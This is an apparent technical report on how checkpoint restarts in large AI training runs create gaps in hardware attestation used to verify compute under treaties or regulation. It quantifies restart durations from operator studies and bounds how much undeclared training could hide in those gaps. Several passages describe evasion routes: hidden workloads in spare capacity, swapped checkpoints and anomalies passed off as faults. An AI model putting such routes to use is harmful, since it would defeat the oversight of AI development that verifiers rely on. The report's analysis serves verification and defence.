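# Checkpoint restarts as gaps in the continuous attestation of AI training runs

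## What checkpoints, restarts and attestation are

Training a large AI model means running one program on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The program will stop many times before it finishes, because a chip fails, a network link drops, or the engineers want to change the code. Each time, the operator resumes from a saved copy of the run, called a checkpoint. For the operator, a restart does little more than delay the run, but it matters more when an outside party has to check what the chips are doing under a treaty or regulation. That party may depend on attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about its identity, configuration or activity, and a restart can interrupt this evidence along with the training.

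The training of K2, an open language model with 65 billion parameters, is a typical example. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), the job ran on 480 graphics processors (GPUs) in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. When one GPU failed, the other 479 had to stop too. The team replaced the failed server with a spare and relaunched the whole job from the most recent checkpoint. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and 480 GPUs is a small cluster by current standards. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

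### Why one failure stops the whole job

Most large runs train synchronously. In each step, every group of GPUs processes its own share of the training data and computes a gradient, a list of small corrections to the model's weights. The groups then add their gradients together, and every GPU applies its part of the summed correction before the next step begins. The sum must include every contribution, so if one GPU drops out, the rest are left waiting. Replacing the failed GPU is not enough to resume training. The communication software typically fixes its list of members when it starts, so all the machines have to rebuild their connections.

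Salpekar and colleagues designed a system that avoids this by dividing the cluster into replicas of thousands of GPUs each and restarting only the replica that contains the fault. While that replica loads its checkpoint, it contributes a gradient of zero and the others go on training. Thousands of GPUs still drop out of training for some minutes, though, and the system doesn't help anyone who wants to know what those GPUs are doing.

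*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of state that a training process needs. Model state is the parameters plus the optimizer state, which is the running statistics the training algorithm uses to calculate each update. Process state includes the GPU's software context, the connections to other machines and the memory buffers. A checkpoint saves the model state. To continue the same run, it also needs the position in the training data and the state of the random number generators, since different batches or random numbers would produce a different model. The machines have to rebuild the process state when they restart. An ordinary checkpoint therefore has no trustworthy record of which machines produced it or what else those machines were doing at the time.

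Checkpoints of large models are too big to write out within a single step, as *FFTrainer* (2025) points out, so operators usually save one every so often. After a failure, the restarted job repeats the steps since the last save. How often an operator can practically save depends heavily on the system. In the *FFTrainer* measurements, saving in the background increased the length of a step sevenfold, while *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a design that saves after every step with less than 0.9% overhead. The ByteDance paper also shows that some stops are deliberate. Runs of several months take in continual changes to data, algorithms and code, so the program may legitimately differ after a restart, and a verifier cannot simply require everything to match what was there before.

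### How attestation works

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the general scheme for attestation and was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. A device collects measurements of itself, signs them and sends them for verification. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values it already holds. A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash of a piece of firmware or a setting, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the firmware or setting changes.

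*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how attestation works on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, largely from driver code and intercepted messages. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU at manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines that key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. The verifier first checks the chain of five certificates that links the GPU to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then requests a report, checks the signature, and compares the report's 64 measurement records with the values NVIDIA publishes as permitted for that version of the driver and firmware. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

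A valid report could be an old one that somebody kept and sent again. To rule this out, the verifier can first send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the device must include in what it signs. The device must therefore have signed the report after the nonce was created. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the device may still have taken the measurements long before signing them, for instance at start-up, and that its state may change immediately after it produces the evidence.

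Continuous attestation tries to limit that problem by checking the machine repeatedly while it runs. *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* (Rogers, 2026) describes a draft framework of this kind from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Rogers argues that start-up checks are not enough because a workload can pass all of them and load unauthorized code an hour later. He runs a company that sells runtime checks and helped to write the framework, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the point also follows from RFC 9334. Despite the name, continuous attestation gives the verifier a series of samples, and sampling every five minutes leaves gaps of up to five minutes even when everything works. A restart makes the problem worse when it lengthens a gap or removes evidence that the samples would have contained.

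No published experiment seems to have followed attestation through restarts on a large GPU cluster. Gu and colleagues had a test machine with eight H100s, but they used only one because the machine's confidential-computing mode (the protected mode that this attestation is part of) did not support several GPUs together.

### Four claims that evidence may support

It is easy to slide from "the GPU passed attestation" to "the GPU is doing what its owner says". Between the two lie several separate claims:

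1. The device is genuine, a real chip from the stated maker.
2. Its software is as expected, so that firmware, driver and settings match approved versions.
3. It is switched on and reachable.
4. It is running the declared workload, the computation that its operator has reported, and nothing besides.

Genuineness is the most robust of these, because it depends on a key built into the chip, which a program crash does not change. The verifier must still trust NVIDIA's certificates and factories, and assume that nobody has opened the chip to extract its secrets. Gu and colleagues exclude such physical attacks from their threat model.

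A report from before the failure describes the GPU's firmware and driver only as they were at that time. If the operator has since reset the machine or installed a new driver, the verifier needs a new report, and perhaps new reference values to check it against.

A signed reply to a nonce shows that the device had power and a working connection at some moment between the challenge and the reply, but a missing reply does not prove the opposite. Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, as Gu and colleagues note, and whoever controls the host machine can cut off the GPU at will. Silence may mean a failed GPU, a broken cable or an operator who has unplugged something, and there is no way to tell which from the silence alone.

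None of this verifies the declared workload. The H100's report covers firmware, driver and configuration, which can be identical whether the GPU is training the declared model, training a different one or idle. The software evidence can be extended through what Birkholz and colleagues call layered attestation, in which each layer measures the next before starting it. The read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel could measure the application, which would give the verifier a fingerprint of the training program. But a training program takes its weights and data as inputs. At a restart it loads a checkpoint, and if somebody gives it a different checkpoint, the same approved program will train a different model.

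The words "nothing besides" matter too, because a declaration can be true but incomplete. An undeclared workload is any computation that the operator has not reported. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) includes tests of an evasion in which hidden training runs as a second process alongside the declared work, using the capacity that work leaves spare. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction for a whole treaty, between checking that declared uses of large-scale computing obey the rules and establishing that there are no undeclared ones. The tools that would address undeclared workloads most directly are not ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and placed on-chip metering of computation and cryptographic proof of training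 among the least mature.

### A prover who wants to stay undetected

How much these distinctions matter depends on who the parties are. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya distinguishes the prover, which operates the hardware and makes claims about it, from the verifier, which demands and checks evidence for those claims. He assumes the hardest case, in which both are states with first-rate hackers. He proposes separate monitors on the network instead of making chip attestation the foundation of his design, because rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's supply chains.

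Cankaya's prover may cheat but wants to avoid being caught. The idea comes from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), a cryptography paper about parties who compute something jointly without trusting one another. *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* (Nargis and Hasan) describes a covert adversary as one that may break the rules in any way, but whose attempts to cheat will be caught by the honest parties with at least some fixed probability, called the deterrence factor. Cankaya turns this into a rule of thumb for treaties: cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. This standard is much easier to meet than making every hidden computation impossible, and it favours the verifier over time because the cheat has to succeed on every attempt.

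Data centres routinely produce anomalies without anybody cheating, whereas in the cryptographic model a failed check always means cheating. In a real installation, a hash mismatch could come from an evasion attempt, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a mistake in the checking software. Cankaya points out that deterrence weakens if the prover can plausibly blame every anomaly on malfunction. If the verifier instead treated every fault as a violation, false alarms would soon cause the agreement to collapse.

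These invented numbers show how much it helps a prover to blame traces of misuse on faults. Suppose that a prover misuses 100 restarts and that each misuse has an independent 1% chance of leaving a trace. The chance of at least one trace is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the verifier can prove that only one trace in ten came from misuse, and must treat the other nine as faults, the chance of a proven detection falls to 1 − 0.999^100, which is less than 10%. The verifier can improve these odds somewhat by learning the normal rate of faults, since a prover whose machines malfunction far more often than anyone else's would look suspicious. Cankaya therefore wants tests before deployment to find the typical false positives, and an agreed procedure of escalating disclosure that ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

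Cankaya argues that a prover cannot just switch off the verifier's monitors, because the verifier would notice that their regular reports had stopped. That alarm works well where interruptions are rare. It is less useful where the evidence comes from the training machines themselves and those machines go down several times a day for honest reasons, because an ordinary restart could also explain a missing report.

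### The restart interval and the attestation gap

The restart interval is the time from the last training step before an interruption to the first step after it. Kim and colleagues measured one recovery on 64 GPUs that took 88 seconds, 35 to initialize and load the checkpoint and 53 to redo lost work. The restart interval includes the 35 seconds and any delay before recovery began, but not the 53 seconds, because the GPUs are taking training steps again by then.

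The attestation gap is the part of the restart interval for which the verifier has no valid evidence of what the hardware was doing. In a restart like K2's, one server is out and 59 healthy ones are waiting. If all 59 answer every nonce throughout, the verifier knows that they are genuine, switched on and running approved software. It does not know whether they are waiting or computing, so the gap is as long as the interval. But an operator can also declare idling, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* treats it as one kind of declared work, alongside serving a model. If the operator declares "idle, then loading a checkpoint" and the verifier has an independent way to check it, the gap could shrink to almost nothing while the job is still down.

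The gap can also differ between machines. The evidence about the job may never have covered what a spare server did before it joined. A server that has "failed" may still be able to compute normally. Kim and colleagues cite production figures from ByteDance in which a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures.

Heartbeats and leases are also meant to keep the evidence continuous. A heartbeat is a signed message that the hardware sends at regular intervals, and its absence raises an alarm. A lease is a permission to operate that expires after a fixed term unless somebody renews it. RFC 9334 describes two similar mechanisms, a watchdog timer that forces a reboot when fresh attestation results stop arriving, and attestation results that carry an expiry time. Heartbeats and leases both have consequences when an expected message or renewal doesn't arrive, and a large training job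 is often interrupted for innocent reasons. Whether the evidence can remain continuous through those interruptions depends on how much of it comes from the job and how much comes from hardware and instruments that keep working while the job is down.

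## What happens during a restart, and how long it takes

A restart can take anywhere from half a minute to two days. The training job is down the whole time. Most machines wait, load data or run tests, while a few leave the job and others replace them. A verifier needs to know what state each machine is in, because an honest report looks very different when a machine is under test than when it is waiting.

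The best public figures come from operators writing about their own systems. They usually want to show how much faster recovery has become, so they tend to describe good configurations. ByteDance has published figures for jobs on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta for jobs on about 32,000 and 98,000. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs but gives more detail on restarts that went wrong. Lablup makes the software that schedules jobs on that cluster.

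### Noticing the failure and finding the machine

If a GPU fails with an error message, the operator usually knows within about a minute. Finding the machine at fault takes another 2 to 15 minutes, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. Failures without a clear message are harder to diagnose, and they make up more than a tenth of ByteDance's incidents. Typically the job hangs, and the logs stay empty until a timeout expires. *FFTrainer* puts the default timeout at 10 minutes, while the ByteDance paper mentions timeouts of 30 and 60 minutes.

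GPUs in a hung job can look busy. Salpekar and colleagues explain that communication software commonly keeps a small program running on the GPU to check repeatedly whether the expected data has arrived. On an H100 with NVIDIA's standard library, this program occupies 4 of the chip's 132 processing units. A monitor that recorded only whether each GPU was running something would probably show an active cluster for several minutes after training had stopped.

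Operators can avoid waiting for the timeout by checking the machines directly. ByteRobust, the system in the ByteDance paper, queries network components every 30 seconds and detects a lost GPU in 10 seconds. These checks put no load on the GPUs. In *FFTrainer*, each server sends the controller a heartbeat message every second, which cut detection time to 6 seconds on a small test cluster.

When a job hangs, Meta's engineers collect traces from every GPU and work out which GPU is waiting for which, until they find one holding up the rest. Salpekar and colleagues tested the tool used for this by injecting about 1,500 faults into jobs of a few hundred GPUs each, and it identified the correct server in 97.8% of cases.

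ByteRobust takes a cruder approach. It compares where each process is stuck in the program, treats the unusual ones as suspects, and removes the whole group of machines that the suspects have in common. On a 9,600-GPU job, such a group may contain eight machines when only one or two are faulty. In one case in the ByteDance paper, the system removed six machines and started replacements. Several days of background stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective cores, while the other four were apparently healthy. The job had restarted long before the tests finished, so a verifier who monitors only the job would lose track of the removed machines, which are out for much longer than the restart takes.

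Some faults take far longer to find. A GPU may return wrong numbers without reporting an error, a problem known as silent data corruption. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to identify the machines responsible. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues count 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers during training on 32,000 GPUs. All of them came from seven servers, and the investigations took several hours to several days.

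### Tests on the stopped machines

When its routine checks clearly point to one machine, ByteRobust replaces that machine without further tests. Otherwise it suspends the job and starts diagnostics. For a communication error, it first runs NVIDIA's diagnostic program on the GPUs. If that finds nothing, the GPUs within each machine exchange data to test their connections, and then neighbouring machines do the same. If the training loss has become an invalid number, every machine also trains a small reference model for one step, with identical weights and input. The results should agree bit for bit, so any machine whose result differs is faulty.

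If all the tests pass, ByteRobust treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job crashes again, it undoes recent changes to the code. If that fails too, it replays a cut-down version of the training job on parts of the cluster. The ByteDance paper illustrates the replay with 24 machines, numbered from 0 to 23. In the first round, each group has four consecutive machines, and the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. In the second round, the machines are grouped by their remainder when divided by six, and the fault appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19. Machine 13 is the only one in both faulty groups, so two rounds are enough to find it.

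Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, only 1.2% of failures needed the replay. Removing a machine based on the routine checks resolved 32.5%, and undoing code changes resolved 9.2%. But the difficult cases take a long time. After an invalid loss value, ByteRobust took 71 minutes on average from locating the fault to a successful restart, compared with 93 seconds for an ordinary GPU software error.

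Because of these tests, a verifier can't expect the GPUs to be idle while the job is down. They may be exchanging data at full speed or training a small language model as part of a legitimate repair. An operator would have to declare diagnostics as a separate workload and give some account of what they compute. Tests can also change the machines' settings. The ByteDance paper describes a case in which NVIDIA's diagnostic program removed the operators' limit on the GPUs' clock frequency, and training ran more slowly afterwards.

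### Replacing machines

What happens to a failed machine depends on the fault. Lablup sorts NVIDIA driver error codes by the remedy they require. A page fault in GPU memory requires only a restart of the program, while errors on the links between GPUs require a GPU reset. If a GPU has disappeared from the machine's internal connection, the whole server has to reboot. After a software crash, the job may resume on the same machines, but after a hardware fault it usually resumes with a server that was not part of it before.

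The simplest and slowest way to replace a server is to stop the job, return all its machines to the scheduler and request a complete new set. At Meta this step alone could take up to five minutes. *FFTrainer* breaks down the recovery time for LLaMA2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 16 and 128 GPUs. The conventional baseline took 899 seconds to recover on the smaller cluster and 994 seconds on the larger one. In both cases it spent 392 seconds creating new pods (the software containers in which the job runs on each server) and 421 seconds installing programs in them. Setting up software, which hardly involves the GPUs, therefore took more than four-fifths of the restart.

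*FFTrainer* avoids most of this by putting a complete software image on every available server before the job begins. Total recovery time fell to 26 seconds on 16 GPUs and 29 seconds on 128. The test cluster used consumer RTX 4090 cards, and nobody seems to have shown that a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs can restart that quickly after a hardware failure.

Large operators instead rely on warm standbys, spare machines that they have already checked and set up. In ByteRobust, a standby tests itself, installs the software and sleeps in a low-power mode until the controller wakes it. The operators use past failure rates to estimate how many machines might fail at once, and keep enough standbys to cover 99% of cases, which is four for a job on 1,024 machines. In simulated failures, recovery with standbys was up to 10.87 times faster than requeuing the whole job. Standbys also help with verification,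 because only the replaced machines change and the rest keep their software environment.

A spare server recorded as withdrawn for poor performance can still be powered, connected and available for other work. The cluster that Lablup studied has 63 servers, and the main training job used 60 of them. When the operators suspected a server of slowing the job down, they kept it out by running a separate session on that server alone. Three servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, and one of them spent 793 hours, or 33 days, in single-server sessions while the main job ran without it.

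### Reconnecting, loading and the first step

Once the machines are in place, they rebuild their connections by exchanging addresses and setting up communication groups. The GPUs have almost nothing to compute during this stage. With Meta's own version of the communication library, it took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. *FFTrainer* quotes 1,000 seconds for the standard tools on only 2,048 GPUs, so most of the difference between operators seems to come from the software.

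Next, every machine loads its part of the checkpoint. On the cluster in Lablup's report, the median loading time over 20 sessions was 31 minutes. This includes reading about 200 GB of training data per server as well as the checkpoint. While the machines load, the storage network is busy and the GPUs mostly wait. The average reading speed was only 21.5% of the storage system's theoretical maximum. Requests queued up on the way, and a few machines finished later than the others.

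Early in the same project, startup took more than eight hours because 60 servers reading many small pieces of data at once overwhelmed the storage system. The problem had not appeared in tests with two to four servers, and each server's traffic looked normal. After the teams reorganised the data files and adjusted the storage, startup took less than eight minutes. A verifier watching in the first weeks would have seen 480 GPUs do almost nothing for a working day, and although the reason was innocent, the operators could not at first have explained it.

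ByteRobust avoids the storage system by keeping copies of the checkpoint in the memory and local disks of other servers in the job. It might remove a group of machines together, so it places each copy outside the original's group to keep one removal from destroying both.

The first training step after a restart is also slow. At Meta it can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the program still has to compile code and fetch the first batches of data. Salpekar and colleagues measured each of these stages only once at large scale, since repeating the experiment would have been too expensive, and they warn that some of the times vary a lot.

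After that, the GPUs run at full speed, but at first they only repeat the work done since the last checkpoint. In the runs that Lablup examined, the operators usually saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours, and an abnormal stop erased 0.98 hours of training on average. From outside, these rolled-back steps look like any other training, so somebody has to account for them separately. ByteRobust nearly eliminates them by saving a checkpoint after every step.

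### Planned restarts and changes to the code

Engineers also stop jobs on purpose. The ByteDance paper reports about 55,000 incidents across all the company's language-model training over three months, and 17.3% of them were manual restarts to change code or data. The share was 11.4% in a three-month run of a conventional model with more than 70 billion parameters, and 24.8% in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each piece of text. The newer design needed more custom code, and the engineers kept tuning it. In a job on just 1,000 GPUs, failures and deliberate changes together led to 28 separate runs in ten days.

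For these restarts, ByteRobust uses a method called a hot update, which stops the training program, changes the code and starts again on the same machines without rebuilding the software environment. In ByteDance's comparison on 2,048 to 16,384 NVIDIA L20 GPUs, the hot update took 46 to 65 seconds, depending on the size of the cluster, while requeuing the full job took 454 to 768 seconds. A verifier would therefore have reason to question an operator with a similar system who says that a small code change requires 15 minutes of downtime.

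Planned and unplanned restarts can overlap. Jobs fail so often that ByteRobust holds back less urgent code changes until the next failure, or for up to 24 hours if there is none. A restart caused by a broken GPU may also introduce a new version of the training program. ByteRobust records every change in a database, which an operator could in principle show to a verifier. Engineers also sometimes go back a few steps on purpose to check that the new code gives exactly the same results as the old.

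### When the restart itself fails

The times so far mostly assume that the restart works, but most restarts in the logs that Lablup analysed didn't. The scheduler can retry a failed job automatically after a delay, which the operators set to 10 minutes. With overhead, attempts came about 11 minutes apart. Over 73 days there were 12 series of retries, totalling 73 attempts. Four series got training going again. The other eight failed, mostly because of software or network problems that a restart could not fix. One job trained for 25.4 hours and then failed 30 times in a row, which at 11 minutes an attempt comes to about five and a half hours.

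When people restarted the job by hand, the median gap before the next attempt was 2 minutes, with a range of 0 to 430 minutes. Of 104 manually started sessions, 13 (12.5%) reached training. Lablup compares this with the 33.3% success rate of the automatic series, but notes that the comparison favors the series because each contains several attempts. Total interruption time is a more useful measure. Its median was 1.9 hours in the four cases where automatic retries succeeded and 3.3 hours in the 17 cases where people restored the job. The longest interruption lasted 53 hours. People could take a long time to respond to failures at night or on weekends.

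In another case, the operators had replaced some hardware but had not renewed its GPU licences, so the scheduler could not find 60 usable servers. The job needed all 60 at the same time, so the retries failed for hours.

On this cluster, a verifier may see the same machines start, load for a while and stop again many times, rather than stop once and recover. Normal interruptions also vary so widely in length that a long one is weak evidence of anything. An interruption of three hours was typical here, though it would be extraordinary for ByteRobust.

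### What changes at 100,000 GPUs

Meta lost 3% to 5% of its training time to failures on 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect a much larger loss at about 100,000 GPUs, with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute recovery each time. That would leave 8 minutes of training in every 18, an effective training time of 44%. The calculation doesn't subtract time lost to rolled-back steps, so the share of time spent on new progress would be lower.

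The failure rate in this calculation looks high compared with Meta's earlier data. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same rate would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. A 10-minute recovery would then leave 80% of the time for training. An outside estimate quoted by Lablup falls between the two rates, with one failure every 30 minutes. The paper doesn't explain why failures would be nearly three times as frequent per server, though a very large new cluster may well be less reliable at first.

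Meta's replica system limits this loss by restarting only the replica with the fault. In the full-scale test on 98,000 GPUs, the engineers stopped one of 12 replicas, each with 8,192 GPUs. The other 11 stalled for about three minutes while the system detected the failure, removed the stopped replica and repeated the interrupted step. They then trained normally without it. Training stalled again for about 100 seconds when the replica rejoined.

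Together, these stalls come to more than four and a half minutes, whereas Salpekar and colleagues give a total of about three. The lower figure seems to reflect two later fixes. One removes a 45-second delay caused by a feature that smooths sudden changes in power use, and the other corrects a bug that added another 45 seconds. The engineers had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

The effective training time of 80% comes from the following calculation. In each 18-minute period there are 8 minutes of normal training, 3 minutes of stall and 7 minutes with 11 of the 12 replicas at work:

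(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68% and must be a slip.) With the stalls the engineers measured, the result is about 72%. Either way, it is a large improvement on 44%, if failures are as frequent as the paper assumes.

The 8,192 GPUs of the affected replica still drop out for about 10 minutes after each failure. At the paper's assumed failure rate, the job would be missing at least one replica more than half the time, so a verifier could learn little about any particular machine from the fact that the job is running.

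### Comparing the measurements

Most papers on this subject start from the figures for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Its training on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. GPU problems caused more than half of them, according to *MoFa* (2025), a study of training performance by the AIH Training Team. The ByteDance paper gives one interruption every 2.78 hours for the same run, or about 466 in total, which probably includes planned ones.

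Failure rates differ less between runs once they are adjusted for cluster size. Per 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions a day, Meta's later job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3, and Lablup's cluster had about 7 for each day of training time. ByteDance's two large runs had 1.6 and 3.5, including planned restarts. A verifier could start from this range to judge whether an operator's machines fail suspiciously often, but the range is so wide that an operator could triple its restarts and still match the rate of an honest cluster.

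Durations are harder to compare because the studies start and stop timing at different points. ByteRobust reports an effective training time of up to 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The other 3% is about 65 hours, or an average of about 22 minutes for each of the run's 175 incidents. That is much longer than the 46 to 65 seconds for a hot update because it also includes detection, diagnosis and the difficult cases. *MoFa* gives mean repair times from a cluster of several thousand GPUs. Restarting only the failed processes took 141 seconds, replacing a faulty server 262, and rescheduling the whole job 307. Weighted by the reported frequency of each case, the average is 230 seconds.

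The intervals between stops in the table below were calculated from the published counts and rates, except for Lablup's 56 hours and Meta's 18 minutes. The two durations marked "average" were also calculated this way.

| Study | GPUs | How often the job stopped | Duration | What the duration covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, as Lablup reports it | up to 16,384 | every 3.1 hours, unexpected stops only | – | – |
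| *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, two production runs | 9,600 | every 12 hours and every 6 hours, planned stops included | 22 minutes (average, three-month run) | all time lost, divided by the number of incidents |
| The same paper, hot updates | 2,048–16,384 | – | 46–65 seconds | request for a code change until the job resumes |
| Lablup | 480 in use, 504 in total | every 56 hours of training | 31 minutes (median) | start of a session until loading ends |
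| The same report, whole interruptions | 480 in use, 504 in total | – | 1.9 hours (automatic) and 3.3 hours (manual), medians | end of one training session to the start of the next, failed attempts included |
| *MoFa* | thousands | – | 141–307 seconds | mean repair time, by type of restart |
| *FFTrainer* | 16–128 | test failures | 26–29 seconds, against 899–994 for a conventional system | detection until the state is loaded |
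| Salpekar and colleagues, ordinary restarts | about 32,000 | every 2.6 hours | 5–8 minutes (average) | training time lost, divided by the number of interruptions |
| The same paper, ordinary restarts | about 100,000 | every 18 minutes | 10 minutes | stall of the whole job, without rolled-back steps |
| The same paper, one replica restarted | 98,000 | one test failure | 3 minutes, then 100 seconds | stall of the healthy replicas only |

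## How much undeclared computation restarts could hide

If a verifier has no evidence of what the GPUs did during a restart, it has to consider that they may have been running an undeclared workload. How much this attestation gap matters depends on how much computation could fit into these intervals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done and the verifier checks it. The operator then tries to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Restart intervals without evidence count towards those hours.

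### The upper bound

A simple product gives the most computation that restarts could hide:

undeclared FLOP ≤ idle GPUs × lost time in seconds × achievable FLOP per second per GPU

Operators publish the first two numbers. For the third, 4×10^14 FLOP per second is a reasonable assumption for H100-class GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account of that project, reports 3.8 to 4.3×10^14 per GPU in training, depending on the configuration, and 4×10^14 in the standard setup with 16,384 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues measured about 4.5×10^14 on 98,000 GPUs. Engineers had carefully tuned the programs in both cases, so a hidden job is unlikely to run faster. But these rates are only about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum of about 10^15. A verifier who wants a limit that holds for any program should use that maximum, which makes every result below 2.5 times larger. Lower-precision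 arithmetic could raise the limit further.

Meta kept the effective training time of the Llama 3 run above 90%, and it reported interruptions for a period of 54 days. At most 10% of that time, or 130 hours, was therefore lost:

16,384 × 466,560 s × 4×10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 3.1×10^24 FLOP

If the 419 unexpected interruptions caused all of the lost time, each accounted for 18.6 minutes on average, enough time for 7.3×10^21 FLOP of undeclared computation. Including the 47 planned interruptions lowers the average to 16.7 minutes but doesn't change the total.

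The ByteRobust run lost about 3% of three months on 9,600 GPUs, or about 9×10^23 FLOP. The true loss was probably a little higher, since 97% is the highest effective training time that *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* reports for the run.

If 98,000 GPUs stop for 10 minutes, that single stall could hide up to 2.4×10^22 FLOP, more than three times the bound for an average interruption of the Llama 3 run.

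These totals grow with the number and speed of the chips, so they will soon be out of date. The ratio of hidden to declared computation is more stable. If the effective training time is a fraction e of the total, and hidden work runs as fast as declared work, the ratio is at most (1 − e)/e. That limit is 3% for ByteRobust and 11% for Llama 3. It is 127% for the 100,000-GPU cluster with conventional restarts, where Salpekar and colleagues expect an effective training time of 44%, so the lost time could hold more computation than the training run itself. If failures came every 50 minutes, as Meta's earlier failure rate implies, the limit would fall to 25%.

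### Comparison with legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and classifies it as a systemic risk, if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The figure is unchanged in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, in its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose. To count, a model must also be able to generate certain kinds of output, such as language. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

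| Case | Idle GPUs | Lost time | Upper bound | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 54 days | 16,384 | 130 hours | 3.1×10^24 FLOP | 31% | 31 times |
| ByteRobust, three months | 9,600 | 65 hours | 9.0×10^23 FLOP | 9% | 9 times |
| One stall at Meta's largest scale | 98,000 | 10 minutes | 2.4×10^22 FLOP | 0.2% | 24% |

Models may exceed either threshold, but a provider whose model crosses 10^25 has to notify the Commission within two weeks, as Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains, and then has additional duties. A treaty could set different limits, but these thresholds give a sense of scale. Restarts in a run like Llama 3 could not hide the training of a whole model above the higher threshold, but they might hide that of one well above the lower.

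The law counts cumulative computation, so hidden work could also push a declared model over the threshold. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as counting toward the total. If effective training time is 90%, hidden work could add at most 11% to the declared total, which would cross the threshold only if that total was already above 9×10^24. According to Mondaq, the guidelines accept estimates within a 30% margin of error, so restarts are a smaller problem here than ordinary estimation error.

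Restart gaps become more serious when an operator has several sites or one very large one. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. A verifier therefore has to add up the unverified time at every site. The gaps in four runs like Llama 3 could together hide 1.2×10^25 FLOP. On a 98,000-GPU cluster, 425 ten-minute stalls would be enough for 10^25 FLOP. That many stalls would take a little over five days at one failure every 18 minutes, or about 15 days at one every 50 minutes.

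### Why the real capacity is smaller

The bound treats all lost time as idle time, but the GPUs are busy for much of it. Effective training time counts only useful training, so the lost time includes steps that were later rolled back. Judging by the typical figures in the Lablup report, repeated training made up roughly a quarter to a third of the time lost on that cluster.

Rolled-back steps could account for a much larger share of the lost time in other runs. Salpekar and colleagues describe a system that writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If the whole job had to restart from that checkpoint, a failure at a random moment would force it to repeat about 17 minutes of work on average. If the Llama 3 run had saved at the same interval, rolled-back steps would explain nearly all of the 18.6 minutes it lost per interruption, and the GPUs would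 have been idle for very little of that time.

Saving checkpoints also takes time. In ByteDance's tests on 16,384 GPUs, a conventional save stopped training for about 13 seconds. With one save every half hour, these pauses take up 0.7% of the run, separate from any time lost to restarts.

A verifier can subtract these items only if it has evidence for them. An operator might claim to have repeated 17 minutes of training when its latest checkpoint was a few seconds old. ByteRobust saves after every step, so an operator using a similar system would need to explain a large loss of work.

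The other limit is that undeclared work has to start and stop too. Suppose that it needs a setup time s, which covers loading its own state at the beginning and saving its results at the end, and that the restart interval lasts for a time g. The usable share of the interval is

(g − s)/g

or zero if s is longer than g. The table applies this to intervals of 1, 10 and 18.6 minutes. The setup times are borrowed from measurements of ordinary restarts, because nobody seems to have measured them for hidden work.

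| Setup time s | Comparable measurement | g = 1 min | g = 10 min | g = 18.6 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | *FFTrainer* recovery on a small cluster | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| 1 minute | ByteRobust hot update | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 minutes | rescheduling a whole job, in *MoFa* | 0% | 50% | 73% |
| 10 minutes | conventional recovery on about 10,000 GPUs, in the ByteDance paper | 0% | 0% | 46% |

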